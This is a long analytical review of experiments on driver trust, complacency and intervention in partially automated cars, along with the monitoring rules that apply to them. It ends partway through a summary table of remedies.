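Situation awareness means understanding what is going on around the car and what is likely to happen next. As reliability went up, trust rose and self-rated situation awareness fell. One participant in the group with perfect suggestions said she had virtually stopped observing the surroundings in the last few drives and just followed the advice. This looks like complacency and fits the worry that trust makes people stop watching.

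The awareness scores are hard to interpret, however, because Li and colleagues averaged nine questions, some of which asked how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. A participant who found an unreliable car more demanding would therefore score higher without necessarily understanding the road any better. The experiment also varied reliability rather than trust, so reliable advice could have raised trust and reduced attention without either affecting the other.

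The last column of the table is even weaker evidence about trust. The share of suggestions that participants followed almost exactly matched the share that were correct, and they made the right choice in 98% of drives. They seem mostly to have looked at the crossing and decided for themselves. The group with perfect advice never had an error to catch, so we cannot tell whether its lower awareness scores would have led to mistakes. With seven seconds and two keys, the decision was also much easier than the one a driver faces in a cut-out.

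Of these studies, only the one by Körber and colleagues was designed to change trust and also recorded collisions. Its results make it plausible that encouraging people to trust a car can cause crashes, but they do not show that trust, separately from expectation, makes a driver wait while looking at an obstacle.

### The cost of too little trust

Making drivers distrust the car would be the simplest way to address any risk from high trust, but it can lead to disuse, in which people reject automation that would have helped them. Lee and See describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined their benefit. Pipkorn and colleagues recommend designing supervised automation so that trust is low enough for drivers to respond properly but high enough that they don't switch it off.

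Disuse means that the driver switches the automation off and drives manually. None of the 15 drivers who steered for themselves in the later cut-out experiment crashed. Disuse leads to more deaths only if supervised automation prevents more crashes than it causes when drivers fail to intervene. Otherwise, its main effects are some lost comfort for the driver and some lost sales for the carmaker.

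Too little trust can also lead to needless interventions. Britten and colleagues cite simulator experiments in which drivers had to take over while a Level 3 car was already avoiding a collision. Some left the lane unsafely or hit the obstacle, and others braked too hard or changed lanes unnecessarily. Because these drivers were required to take over, the results show what can go wrong but not how often distrustful drivers would intervene. In another experiment, where drivers could choose whether to intervene, between 15.7% and 25.5% did so while the car was braking for a vehicle that had cut in, and some of these interventions led to collisions.

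These risks are smaller in a Level 2 car, where a driver who is unsure whether the car will cope is supposed to intervene. Braking for an obstacle that the car would have handled usually does little harm, while waiting for a car that will not act can do serious harm.

Distrust does not always make people switch the automation off, either. The LSE article describes a second group of Autopilot users who trusted the system less and felt they had to be more cautious. They kept using it anyway and tried to manage the stress. Their caution may have made them quicker to intervene, but they were also much less sure when and how the system might behave unexpectedly.

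Drivers can trust a car to different degrees for different tasks, so they don't have to compromise between high and low trust. A driver can trust the car to keep its lane and its distance while knowing that it may not stop for a stationary object. This driver has no reason to switch the automation off on an ordinary road, or to wait for it to react when the car in front swerves.

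## Learning the system's limits from instruction and from experience

A driver's expectations of a car depend on their mental model of it, which is their idea of what it consists of, how it works and why it does what it does. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) uses mental models to explain how drivers react when an automated car fails. The drivers in Experiment 3 formed their model both from trainers, who told them that the car could miss an object in the road, and from then watching it drive for half an hour without a mistake. Despite the warning, more than a quarter of them hit the obstacle.

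### Knowing a limit and expecting it

A driver who has read that a car may not detect stationary objects can answer a question about it correctly. If the car has also failed to slow down for a broken-down van, the driver knows what the failure looks like from the driver's seat and has a better idea of when to stop waiting for the car to brake.

Hoff and Bashir (2015) make a similar distinction in their review of research on trust in automation. Initial learned trust comes from what a person knows about a system before using it, for example from a manual, an advertisement or a class. Dynamic learned trust develops as the person uses the system and sees how it performs. A class held days before the drive can directly affect only initial trust, while dynamic trust can change throughout the drive. Half an hour without problems could therefore influence the driver's trust more than the class did,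 even if the driver remembers everything taught.

How far it should do so depends on which experiences the driver treats as relevant. Suppose that a driver leaves the class thinking that the car will cope with half of all awkward situations, and holds this view as loosely as if it rested on one success and one failure. The car then slows down correctly behind the car ahead ten times. If the driver counts each of these as a success, the estimate becomes:

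(1 + 10) ÷ (2 + 10) = 92%

A driver who counts stationary obstacles separately has not yet seen one, so their estimate stays at 50%. Real drivers don't keep such counts, but the example shows how someone can learn sensibly from experience and still form the wrong expectation.

Some evidence suggests that drivers mix up the two situations. *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) describes a simulator experiment by Itoh (2012) in which some drivers expected adaptive cruise control to brake for a vehicle that had already stopped. Itoh suggested this was because they had repeatedly seen the system respond to vehicles coming to a stop. The test-track drive offered similar evidence. The lead car slowed for some curves, and the participants' car slowed with it every time.

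Experience can also correct a wrong mental model. Russell and colleagues summarise a simulator experiment by Beggiato and Krems (2013), who gave drivers one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control. One was correct, one left out the possible failures, and one included problems that would never occur. The drivers started with different mental models, but these became closer to the system's real behaviour as they used it. The description had a more lasting effect on their trust and acceptance.

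Experience is more likely to teach drivers about limits they meet often. A driver whose car cannot manage sharp bends will probably find out within days. A stationary obstacle that appears from behind another car is much rarer, so a driver may have thousands of trouble-free kilometres to learn from before meeting one.

### What Experiment 3 shows about instruction

According to Pipkorn and colleagues, the classroom training gave drivers specific examples of situations requiring them to intervene, including potholes and objects in the lane. The cut-out was therefore the kind of situation that the class had covered.

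However, the instruction to intervene "whenever needed" left drivers to judge when that was. The class included videos but, as far as the published descriptions show, no practice at making this judgement in a moving car.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* concludes that neither reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented 28% of drivers from crashing. Instruction was therefore not enough, but it may still have prevented some crashes. The experiments cannot show whether it did, because all 76 drivers who faced an obstacle that the car ignored had received at least a manual describing the limits.

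To find out, the researchers would have needed a group that received no information about the limits and then met the same obstacle in a car that did not brake. The drivers in Experiment 1 come closest because they received only brief instructions, but their car braked by itself.

Comparing the manual with the class does not separate the effect of instruction from that of experience either, because only the drivers who had read the manual had also experienced a lane drift. Similar shares of drivers hit the garbage bag in both groups, but the rates would also have been nearly equal if the class and the drift had each prevented a crash or two.

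### The Virginia Tech training experiment

A better way to study instruction is to tell different drivers different things about the same car. Russell and colleagues, at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, did this with 96 drivers, half of them women. They modified the steering of an Infiniti Q50 to work at two levels of ability. The more capable version kept the car centred and managed most curves, while the less capable one wandered between the lane markings and needed the driver's help in curves.

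Half of the drivers for each version received optimistic training, which described the capable steering, and were told that they might have to intervene "in rare circumstances". The other half received cautious training, which described the weaker steering, and were told that they would "likely need to intervene". The training therefore described the wrong steering for half of the drivers.

Participants first drove for about 45 minutes on public roads. They then drove on a test track at 40 mph, where the researchers asked them to text, watch a video or just drive. The table shows what changed when drivers received the optimistic training instead of the cautious one:

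| Measure | Effect of optimistic training | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of hands being off the wheel most of the time, public road | 3.1 times as high | 1.0 to 9.3 |
| The same, just before the surprise event | 3.1 times as high | 1.0 to 9.4 |
| Time looking away on the track, capable car | 6.4 points more | 1.2 to 11.6 |
| Time looking away on the track, less capable car | 4.0 points less | −9.3 to 1.2 |

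On public roads, what drivers had heard about the automated steering affected whether they held the wheel, but how well it steered had no detectable effect. Instruction can therefore affect how drivers supervise. This is evidence against the idea that experience quickly overrides everything a driver has been told.

The effect on holding the wheel is very uncertain, though. Russell and colleagues write that drivers who expected a more capable system were three times as likely to have their hands off the wheel, but their figure of 3.1 is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood. If 20% of drivers with the cautious training had their hands off the wheel, a ratio of 3.1 would mean that 44% of those with the optimistic training did, or about twice as many. Training had no significant effect on holding the wheel across the ordinary test-track trials.

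The surprise event came on the seventh of the 12 trials. In one version, a safety driver in the back secretly steered the car over the right-hand lane marking. In the other, a car ahead swerved away, revealing another vehicle that had braked from 40 to 20 mph. The car gave no warning in either version. Neither the training nor the capability of the steering had a significant effect on how long drivers took to resolve the event.

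The experiment was poorly suited to test whether training helps drivers intervene, so this result is weaker evidence against training than it appears to be. The two training packages differed in what they said about steering, but half of the drivers met an event that called for braking, and a warning about curves gave them no reason to brake sooner. The steering information was relevant to the drivers whose car left its lane, but both packages mentioned worn lane markings as a cause of trouble, so the two groups had partly received the same warning.

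The researchers also measured when the event ended rather than when the driver first responded. If a driver did nothing about the slower vehicle, the event ended when the adaptive cruise control had matched that vehicle's speed, so the result depended on the car's braking as well as the driver's. In 13 cases, the participant had not reacted after six seconds and the experimenter stepped in.

Several drivers who did not brake for the slower vehicle said they had wanted to "see what the car would do". They were looking ahead, and many already had their hands on the wheel. Waiting did no harm because the car could handle a slower vehicle that was still moving. But the drivers may have learned from this that waiting works, which would be a mistake with a stationary obstacle.

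### Five city drives before a silent failure

Half an hour on a test track gives drivers little time to learn from experience. Nkusi and colleagues gave people much more time with the automation and varied what they experienced. They ran two studies in a driving simulator in Munich, with 22 people in the first and 23 in the second. Each participant made five 25-minute drives through a simulated city, with one or two days between drives.

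The researchers asked participants to imagine driving home after a busy day at work and to make the journey as comfortable as possible. A tablet with a quiz, a radio and videos was within reach. Before every drive, the researchers reminded them to monitor the car and the road. Participants could take their hands off the wheel, but the car tracked their gaze and issued warnings based on current European rules and test protocols.

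In the first study, the automation handled everything until the last drive. In the second, participants met five limits on each drive, and the car issued a take-over request for each one. Three of the five were always at junctions. The others included starting from a red light, getting past a postal van and driving in heavy rain. By the fifth drive, these participants had received 20 take-over requests.

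About 19 minutes into that drive, the car in both studies failed silently at a construction barricade. A 10 km/h sign stood about 50 m before the barricade. At the simulated street's 30 km/h limit, drivers reached the sign 5.8 seconds before they would have crashed, almost twice the time available in the cut-out.

| | No earlier limits | Five announced limits per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
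| Intervened before the sign | 3 | 8 |
| Did not intervene before the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 of the 19 | 4 of the 15 |
| Crashed (included in the row above) | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had encountered the system's limits reacted significantly sooner than those who had not (p = .039). Across all possible pairs of one driver from each study, the driver who had encountered limits reacted first in about 67% (95% interval 51% to 84%). The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size could be anything from negligible to large.

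The evidence that meeting limits earlier reduced dangerous outcomes is weaker. Across all drivers, 8 of the 22 who had not met limits earlier crashed or came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, compared with 4 of the 23 who had. If meeting limits had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five (Fisher's exact test). There were too few crashes to compare (two and one, respectively).

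The group as a whole reacted sooner at the barricade, which is still interesting because the opposite was plausible. Nkusi and colleagues had considered that announced limits might make drivers less watchful, since drivers could conclude that the car always detects its limits and announces them. A driver who had learned this from 20 requests would have waited for another one at the barricade, and some may have done so.

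### What the drivers may have learned from the limits

One explanation is that encountering the limits corrected drivers' mental models of the car. Nkusi and colleagues favour this view and point out that drivers who met limits trusted the car less, averaging 3.21 on the trust questionnaire compared with 3.54 for the others (p = .004). On this account, people who have seen the car reach its limits at a junction expect less of it at a barricade.

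The trust ratings don't clearly show that experiencing the system's limits lowered drivers' trust. The second group already trusted the car significantly less before its first drive, when nobody had experienced a limit (p = .017). That early difference must have come from something else, such as the written introduction, differences between the people who signed up, or chance. The gap between the groups also did not change significantly over the five drives. Lower trust may still have helped the second group react, whatever caused it.

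The two groups also took part in separate studies, one in spring and the other in autumn 2024, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between them. In the group that met limits, 35% drove every day, compared with 14% of the other group. Regular drivers might react sooner to a barricade whatever they had learned about the automation. But fewer people in the group that met limits had taken part in a simulator study before, which could have made them slower. With so few participants, differences like these could account for part of the result or make it smaller than it would otherwise have been.

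A second explanation is practice. The drivers in the second study had taken control 20 times in the previous drives and had learned how it felt. Those in the first study may have gone almost two hours without needing to take over. Practice could make people quicker to take over even if their beliefs about the car stayed the same. Which explanation is right may matter less for road safety than for what carmakers should do, because if practice is what helps, showing drivers a list of limits would not replace it.

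The gaze data are inconclusive. Drivers in both studies looked away from the road about 20% of the time, with no significant change from drive to drive. Drivers who had experienced the system's limits looked at the instrument display more. Nkusi and colleagues interpret this as better monitoring, but the take-over requests also appeared on that display. Watching it would not have revealed the failure at the barricade, because it showed the automation as active throughout.

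In the first study, long glances away from the road seemed to become more common over the first four drives, which fits the worry that people relax as they gain experience with a reliable car. In the fifth drive, glances returned to roughly the pattern of the second. The researchers did not test these changes for statistical significance. They suggest that participants knew the fifth drive was the last and may have expected something unusual. If so, participants were more alert at the barricade than they would have been on an ordinary commute.

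The two groups had average ages of about 26 and 28, and only seven of the 45 participants were women. None had used partial automation in a city before. The study therefore shows how some new users respond after about ten days, but provides little evidence about older drivers or people who have owned such a car for years.

Nkusi and colleagues recommend that carmakers prefer overcautious warnings to letting the car attempt situations it may not handle. This is reasonable for situations the car can recognise as difficult, but their results suggest a problem as cars improve. Drivers will meet fewer limits, and so will become more like the first group than the second.

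### Whether one failure is enough

People often respond worst the first time automation fails after working well for a long period. Researchers call this a first-failure effect. If this effect were the main problem, one harmless early failure might be all the training a driver needs.

Some drivers in Experiment 2 hit the garbage bag even though they had experienced the lane drift earlier. A driver could learn from the drift that the car sometimes steers badly, and correct it without hesitation the next time, while still expecting it to detect an obstacle and brake. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that the drift taught these drivers a general lesson ("this car makes mistakes, so I must be ready"), but it does not rule out that they learned a specific one about steering.

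Ebinger and colleagues studied how long the effect of a failure lasts. They put 40 people in a simulated Level 3 car and asked them out loud, eight times per drive, how much they trusted the system at that moment. In the third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane, for about 20 seconds each time. This happened early in the drive for half the participants and late for the other half.

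After the first swerve, trust fell by an average of 31% among drivers who experienced the failures early and 35% among those who experienced them late, a difference that was not significant. In the early group, trust was rising again ten seconds after the second swerve and recovered fully before the end of the 15-minute drive. These drivers also watched the road more when the failure began, but the increase soon faded, and by the end of the drive they were watching it about as much as at the beginning.

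Ebinger and colleagues cite earlier driving experiments with similar results, in which trust fell after a take-over request and had recovered by the next request or the next drive. A single failure seems to make drivers cautious for only minutes if the car then works properly.

Going back to watching videos was not a mistake in this experiment, because the simulated car was a Level 3 system and participants were allowed to do other things. The researchers also told them that each drive used a different version of the system, so they had little reason to apply what they learned in one drive to another. Drivers of a Level 2 car, however, have to keep watching the road after the car recovers, and they know they are still using the same system.

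Drivers whose trust recovers have not necessarily forgotten the lesson, either. A driver may remember for years that the car once swerved, and be ready for it on similar roads, but again rate the car highly because it usually works. Researchers cannot distinguish this driver from one who has forgotten by asking "how much do you trust the system at the moment?"

In the Virginia Tech study, drivers' ratings of trust in the steering did not change significantly after the surprise event, but their behaviour did. In the five trials that followed, they looked away from the road 3.2 percentage points less, and the odds that they had their hands off the wheel most of the time fell by about half. The biggest change came when they were watching videos, when they looked away 8 points less. The researchers had told them that no further surprise was planned, so they were probably not being more careful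 only because they expected another one. But the whole session lasted about four hours, and the researchers did not check whether the drivers were still more careful a week later.

Ebinger and colleagues cite research in which a failure lowered drivers' trust less when they had an explanation for it. A carmaker might welcome this, because a driver who understands why the car failed is less likely to stop using the automation. But if drivers watch more closely for a while because they trust the car less, a reassuring explanation could shorten that period. An explanation would help more if it also covered where the same failure could happen again.

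In all of these experiments, the drivers who faced an obstacle that the car did not respond to did so only once. To find out whether people learn to intervene from this experience, researchers would have to bring them back after weeks of smooth driving and present a different obstacle that the car also does not respond to. They would also need a comparison group that had been told about the first obstacle but had not faced it.

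## Ways of securing the driver's commitment to monitor

Training and experience shape a driver's expectations before a conflict begins. Carmakers can also influence the driver during the trip by prompting them to watch the road, warning them of a conflict or leaving part of the driving to them. A more radical option is to build a car that needs no supervision.

### Commitment and compliance

Monitoring commitment is a driver's constant readiness to watch the road and act without a prompt. Compliance means doing whatever stops the warning, such as looking up when the car beeps or touching the wheel when a message appears. Whether a compliant driver is also committed depends on what they do between prompts and in a conflict that occurs without a warning.

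Drivers can comply with checks on where they are looking without being committed to monitoring, like those who crashed on the test track with their eyes on the road. A committed driver can also fail such a check, because looking at the mirrors and out of the side window before changing lanes means looking away from the road ahead. These glances can count as distraction under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), which the European car-rating programme uses to score new cars.

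*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rule for approving new Level 2 systems, defines driver disengagement broadly, as the system's judgement that the driver is unable to perceive, plan, decide and intervene safely. But UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the rule, acknowledges in the introduction that driver monitoring looks for physical signs and is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

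Researchers can test commitment by staging a conflict without warning and seeing which drivers act. A carmaker cannot do this to its customers, so it measures compliance instead. A remedy that gets more drivers to look at the road has improved compliance, but only an unannounced conflict can show whether it has also improved commitment.

### Reminders to watch the road

Reminder systems become more insistent when the driver ignores them. In the simulated car that Nkusi and colleagues used, the display first showed an instruction to look at the road, then a more urgent version of it, then an instruction to take control, and finally a notice that the automation was shutting down. Warning sounds became more frequent as the sequence progressed. Looking back at the road during either of the first two stages reset the sequence. Because ignoring the reminders becomes steadily more unpleasant and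 obeying them takes almost no effort, drivers should learn to look up before the first one comes.

According to Nkusi and colleagues, the UN rule requires the car to warn a driver who looks away for more than 5 seconds at a time. Euro NCAP gives points for detecting a single glance away of 3 to 4 seconds, and glances away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds. A carmaker must meet the UN limit to get its system approved, but only loses points if it misses the Euro NCAP limits.

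If the driver doesn't respond, UNECE rules require the car to bring itself to a safe stop. Euro NCAP treats a driver as unresponsive if their eyes do not return to the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning. It gives points for a function that then stops the car or slows it to below 10 km/h.

The Euro NCAP limits are from version 1.2, published in July 2026. The UN rule took effect in September 2024. The United Nations (2025) notified member countries of one set of amendments, and a UNECE working party endorsed another in January 2026. The endorsed amendments would let cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on elsewhere. ETSC, a European road-safety group, calls this technology risky in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026).

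According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Norway's delegate welcomed the improved monitoring provisions but worried that the other changes might bring Level 2 systems too close to fully automated driving. The working party sent the draft on for a vote in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also lists an April 2026 proposal that would let cars operate without hands-on requests on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car travels 181 m during a 5-second glance.

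Reminders change how drivers look at the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 11 of the 30 drivers in Experiment 1 looked away for more than 8 seconds at least once. None of the 16 drivers in Experiment 2, who had read a manual and received reminders, did so. If the manual and reminders had no effect, there would be about a 1 in 240 chance of all 11 drivers being in Experiment 1. The median share of glances lasting more than 4 seconds was also lower in Experiment 2, at 0.4% compared with 1.3%.

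However, drivers with reminders spent almost as much time looking away in total:

| Whole drive | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the road | 78.8% | 81.6% |
| Glances away per hour | 566 | 664 |
| Average length of a glance away | 1.35 s | 1.00 s |

The last row follows from the other two. In Experiment 1, for example, drivers looked away for 21.2% of each hour, or 763 seconds, in 566 glances. With reminders, they looked away more often but more briefly. This is still a gain, because long glances are the dangerous ones. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. But drivers who had simply learned how long they could look away before a reminder came would be expected to show the same pattern.

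Reminders come too late to help a driver who looks away just as the car in front swerves in a cut-out. The driver has about 3 seconds before the impact, but the reminder comes after 3.4 seconds in Experiment 2 and after 5 seconds under the UN rule. Reminders can help in this situation only if earlier ones have led the driver to look away less.

Complying is also very easy. In the car that Nkusi and colleagues used, a driver who had looked away for too long could reset the warnings by looking at the road for 0.2 seconds. After too many short glances, resetting them took 2 seconds. A driver who stayed just within the limits could look elsewhere for almost a third of the trip without getting a warning.

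On average, the 45 drivers in that study looked away less than that, but 12 still hit the barricade or came within 1.5 seconds of hitting it. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that monitoring of this kind may not be enough to keep such systems safe in cities. Because no group drove without reminders, we cannot tell how many late reactions the reminders prevented.

Carmakers could set stricter limits, but drivers may not put up with them. According to Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), a feature that causes serious acceptance problems on the road can lose its points. If a car intervenes as well as warns, Euro NCAP lets the carmaker suppress further distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver acknowledges the first. This makes the system less annoying, but a driver can then comply by acknowledging a single warning.

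Nkusi and colleagues suggest adapting the warnings to the driver's gaze over the whole drive, for example by tracking the share of glances that last longer than about a second. Like the algorithm that used the test-track data to identify drivers likely to crash, these warnings would respond to a habit rather than a single lapse.

Even the current limits are worth having, because someone who is asleep or reading cannot respond to an obstacle. But reminders do not help a driver who is already looking at the obstacle and waiting for the car to brake. Requiring hands on the wheel does not solve this problem either, and on the test track it had no detectable effect on crashes.

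### Warnings before a conflict

A take-over request, unlike a reminder, could help drivers who are watching the road but waiting for the car to act. In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022), 33 drivers received such a request before the lead car revealed the balloon car, and none crashed.

The drivers believed they were in a Level 3 car and could read or use a phone or tablet for half an hour. Then came a tone and the message "Autopilot ending". To take over, they had to press two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds, after which a voice said "Drive the car". None of them had their hands on the wheel when the request came. Times in the table are averages:

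| | Request 9 s before | Request 18 s before | Cruise control, no request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| Time from request to hands on wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s | – |
| Time from request to automation off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s | – |
| Said they saw the obstacle before the swerve | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| Said they realised they had to act | 17 | 15 | 15 |
| Time left when they began to steer | 2.5 s | 3.2 s | 2.8 s |
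| Crashed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eight of the 30 drivers in Experiment 3 who met the same kind of balloon car hit it. If the request made no difference, the chance that all eight crashes would fall in that group and none among the 33 drivers who received the request would be about 1 in 660. The true crash rate after a request could still be as high as 10%, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval.

Eleven of the 17 drivers who got the later request did not report seeing the obstacle before the lead car swerved, but all eleven still steered around it in time. Drivers who miss the early view can still avoid a crash if they know that avoiding the obstacle is their job.

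The request ended the automation, so by the time of the cut-out the drivers were in manual control and had no reason to wait for the car. Their success therefore does not mean that the request made them better supervisors. Pipkorn and colleagues say that their findings may not apply to supervised automation.

Nine seconds may also be too short for some people. Three drivers in the 18-second group needed ten seconds or more to switch off the automation. Two of them failed on their first attempt, and the third had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook. Pipkorn and colleagues think these three would probably have responded too late, or even crashed, with the nine-second request.

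The biggest problem is that a car cannot warn about an obstacle it has not detected. In this experiment, the researchers knew where the balloon car was, so they could issue the earlier request 18 seconds before the test car would reach it. The balloon car came into view only about 11 seconds before, too late for a camera on the test car to have triggered that request. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that other vehicles could transmit information about the obstacle, but this would work only if one of them had detected it.

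A supervised car that detects an obstacle in its lane can usually brake by itself. The danger arises when it detects nothing and so neither brakes nor warns the driver. A warning system could have helped the 21 drivers who crashed on the test track only if it had used information their car lacked.

Under UNECE rules, a system that recognises it is approaching one of its limits must inform the driver with enough time to respond. But if the system cannot detect a limit, the manufacturer must document this and convince the approval authority that the system is safe despite it. It is hard to see how a manufacturer could do so for stationary obstacles without relying on the driver to notice them.

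Warnings still help with limits that a car can detect, such as heavy rain or a junction it cannot handle. Experiencing announced limits may also help drivers react sooner to an unannounced one, as the five city drives suggested.

### Leaving the driver to steer

In shared control, the driver and the car steer together. The car adds force at the wheel, which the driver can feel and override, but the driver has to keep steering. Someone who is already steering has little reason to wonder whether the car will swerve by itself, and Victor and colleagues suggest shared control as a way to make it clear to drivers that they are in charge.

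The closest evidence on how this might work in a conflict comes from the 15 drivers in the 2022 experiment who used cruise control and did all the steering themselves. On average, they started to swerve 0.47 seconds after the lead car did. In Experiment 3, where the car did the steering, the median driver who did not have to hold the wheel took about 1.9 seconds to start swerving. Pipkorn and colleagues think the cruise-control drivers were unlikely to expect the system to steer around the obstacle, because the system clearly did not steer.

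This is not a test of shared control, though, because the cruise control gave no steering assistance. If a car did most of the steering and the driver added small corrections, the driver might come to expect the car to swerve too. The benefit could therefore shrink as the assistance improves, which would be another example of Bainbridge's irony.

Assisting drivers only when the car strays from its path might limit complacency. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) cite an experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues (2015) in which continuous steering support had after-effects, but support given only when needed did not. Cabrall and colleagues attribute the after-effects to complacency.

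Drivers may object that they bought the system to avoid steering. Some would switch shared control off, but they would then be driving manually, which is not obviously more dangerous than supervising badly. Regulators are a more practical obstacle, because they are moving towards allowing longer periods with hands off the wheel.

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* scheme, which grades Level 2 systems, assesses "Driving Collaboration" separately from driver monitoring. A car that offers such a system must now score at least 50% on each to earn any driver-monitoring points in the safety rating, so better monitoring cannot make up for poor collaboration. Euro NCAP says this requirement is meant to prevent overreliance.

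### A computer that backs up the driver

Backup automation reverses the roles, so the driver drives and the computer steps in only when the driver's attention lapses. Whenever drivers are paying attention, they have something to do and aren't waiting for the car to act.

Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, tested the idea with 31 people who steered a simulated car at 70 km/h and repeatedly had to change a CD. If they looked away for 1.5 seconds, the computer took over the steering, and it returned control once they had looked at the screen for 4.5 seconds. Participants kept to their lane better with this backup than when they steered alone, and found the drive less demanding.

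The researchers also tried the opposite, switching the automation off when the driver looked away. Participants then strayed further from the centre of the lane than with the backup. Some reminder systems on sale do much the same as a last resort, which leaves an inattentive driver to steer. However, the simulated road had no obstacles or other traffic, so the experiment did not test how drivers respond to conflicts.

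The larger Delft study, by Cabrall and colleagues, did include conflicts. They assigned 91 university students to one of seven conditions and analysed data from 89. Everyone did a memory task on a laptop beside the simulator, repeating the last number shown. During a drive of less than three minutes, they came upon a fallen tree, with about 5 seconds to respond, and then a stalled motorcycle, with about 2 seconds. The automation did not avoid either.

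In two of the four backup versions, the computer took over whenever the driver was looking away. In the other two, it took over only when the driver was looking away and it predicted that the car would leave the road or hit something. One version in each pair had a display showing when the backup was active. Without the display, participants believed they were driving an ordinary car.

| Condition | Encounters with a hazard | No response | Collisions |
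|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised automation, hands off | 26 | 12 (46%) | At least 12 |
| Supervised automation, one hand on wheel | 26 | 4 (15%) | At least 4 |
| Backup by gaze, with display | 26 | 0 | 6 |
| Backup by gaze, no display | 26 | 0 | 6 |
| Backup by gaze and danger, with display | 24 | 2 (8%) | 17 |
| Backup by gaze and danger, no display | 26 | 1 (4%) | 16 |
| No automation | 24 | 0 | 0 |

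Cabrall and colleagues counted 16 non-responses in 52 encounters with supervised automation (31%) and three in 102 with a backup (3%). The true difference is probably smaller. They looked for steering or braking in the recorded data for supervised automation, but relied on an experimenter's notes about whether the driver was trying to avoid the hazard for the backup versions. In another five collisions with a backup, the notes were unclear about whether the driver had noticed the hazard. Counting those as non-responses would raise the backup rate to 8%.

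The collisions are a more serious problem. Participants hit the hazard in 45 of the 102 encounters with a backup, but never when they drove without any automation. The researchers attributed 37 of these collisions to artefacts of the simulation. The system malfunctioned in 18, and in the other 19 the driver tried to avoid the hazard but could not get control back from the computer.

Those 19 cases point to a weakness in the design. Because of a programming error, drivers had to look at the road for 4 seconds, twice as long as planned, before the system treated them as attentive. A driver who looked up and saw the motorcycle 2 seconds away could not do that in time. Any real backup would have to give way as soon as the driver steers or brakes, as UNECE already requires of Level 2 systems.

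The researchers conclude that adding the danger criterion did not make driving less safe, based on how much time the cars spent off the road and how safe the participants felt. The criterion reduced the time under computer control from 56% to 17%. But the conclusion about safety looks premature, because participants collided in 33 of 50 encounters when the criterion was in use, compared with 12 of 52 when it was not. Some of the difference in collisions may come from the malfunctions, or from the gaze-only versions slowing the car more often.

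The gaze results are more encouraging. Participants were visually distracted 54% of the time when they drove with a backup, 53% when they drove without automation, and 75% when they supervised. Most of the difference seems to come from letting people drive rather than from the backup. Participants got no reminders to look up, so their lower distraction is better evidence of commitment than shorter glances in a car that issues reminders.

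Keeping a hand on the wheel also seemed to help those who supervised the automation, unlike on the test track. Ten of the 13 participants with their hands off the wheel did not respond to the tree, compared with two of the 13 with a hand on it. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 200 times. However, two participants in each group did not respond to the motorcycle.

These participants were looking away most of the time, whereas the test-track drivers were mostly watching the road. Holding the wheel might remind a distracted person that they are still responsible for steering, without changing what an attentive person expects of the car. Cabrall and colleagues add that some participants may not have known which responses the simulator allowed. Holding the wheel would have made that clearer.

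Carmakers already have a reason to sell a mild form of backup. To score intervention points for distraction, Euro NCAP requires the car's collision warning or emergency braking to act at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is looking away. At 70 km/h, a car covers 3.9 m in that time. If it uses those metres to brake at 8 m/s², it can avoid an impact that would otherwise have happened at:

√(2 × 8 × 3.9) = 7.9 m/s, or 28 km/h

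A driver who has been watching the obstacle and waiting would not get this benefit, because the car would classify them as attentive and act at the normal time. If its sensors had missed the obstacle, the car would do nothing, whatever the driver's state.

### Automation that does not rely on the driver

Victor and colleagues argue that carmakers cannot rely completely on drivers to make up for what the automation misses, because drivers who wait for the car to act may run out of time. Carmakers should therefore either build automation that needs no supervisor or make it unmistakable that the driver must take an active part.

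The first option removes the need for commitment, but the automation must then handle every conflict within its operating limits at least as safely as human drivers, who rarely have serious crashes. Victor and colleagues cite Swedish figures of one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 39.1 million km on all roads, and one per 126 million km on motorways.

It takes a lot of driving to show that a car meets this standard. If its true crash rate were one per L kilometres, the chance of covering D kilometres without a crash would be e^(−D/L), which falls to 5% when D is three times L. Even with no crashes, a carmaker would therefore need about 117 million km on all roads, or 378 million km on motorways, to be 95% confident that its car was no worse than human drivers.

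Waiting for this evidence could also allow crashes that the automation would have prevented. Victor and colleagues call this dilemma "crash-22", because automation may both prevent and cause crashes.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reports that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Driverless taxis do not help people who already own a Level 2 car. Their realistic options are remedies that keep the driver involved.

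### Where each remedy acts

A driver who intervenes has to look at the road, be ready to take the wheel, expect that the car may not act, and then steer or brake in time. The remedies act on different parts of this chain:

| Remedy | Acts mainly on | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attention reminders | Looking | No glances over 8 s in Experiment 2, but 21 of 76 drivers with reminders crashed |
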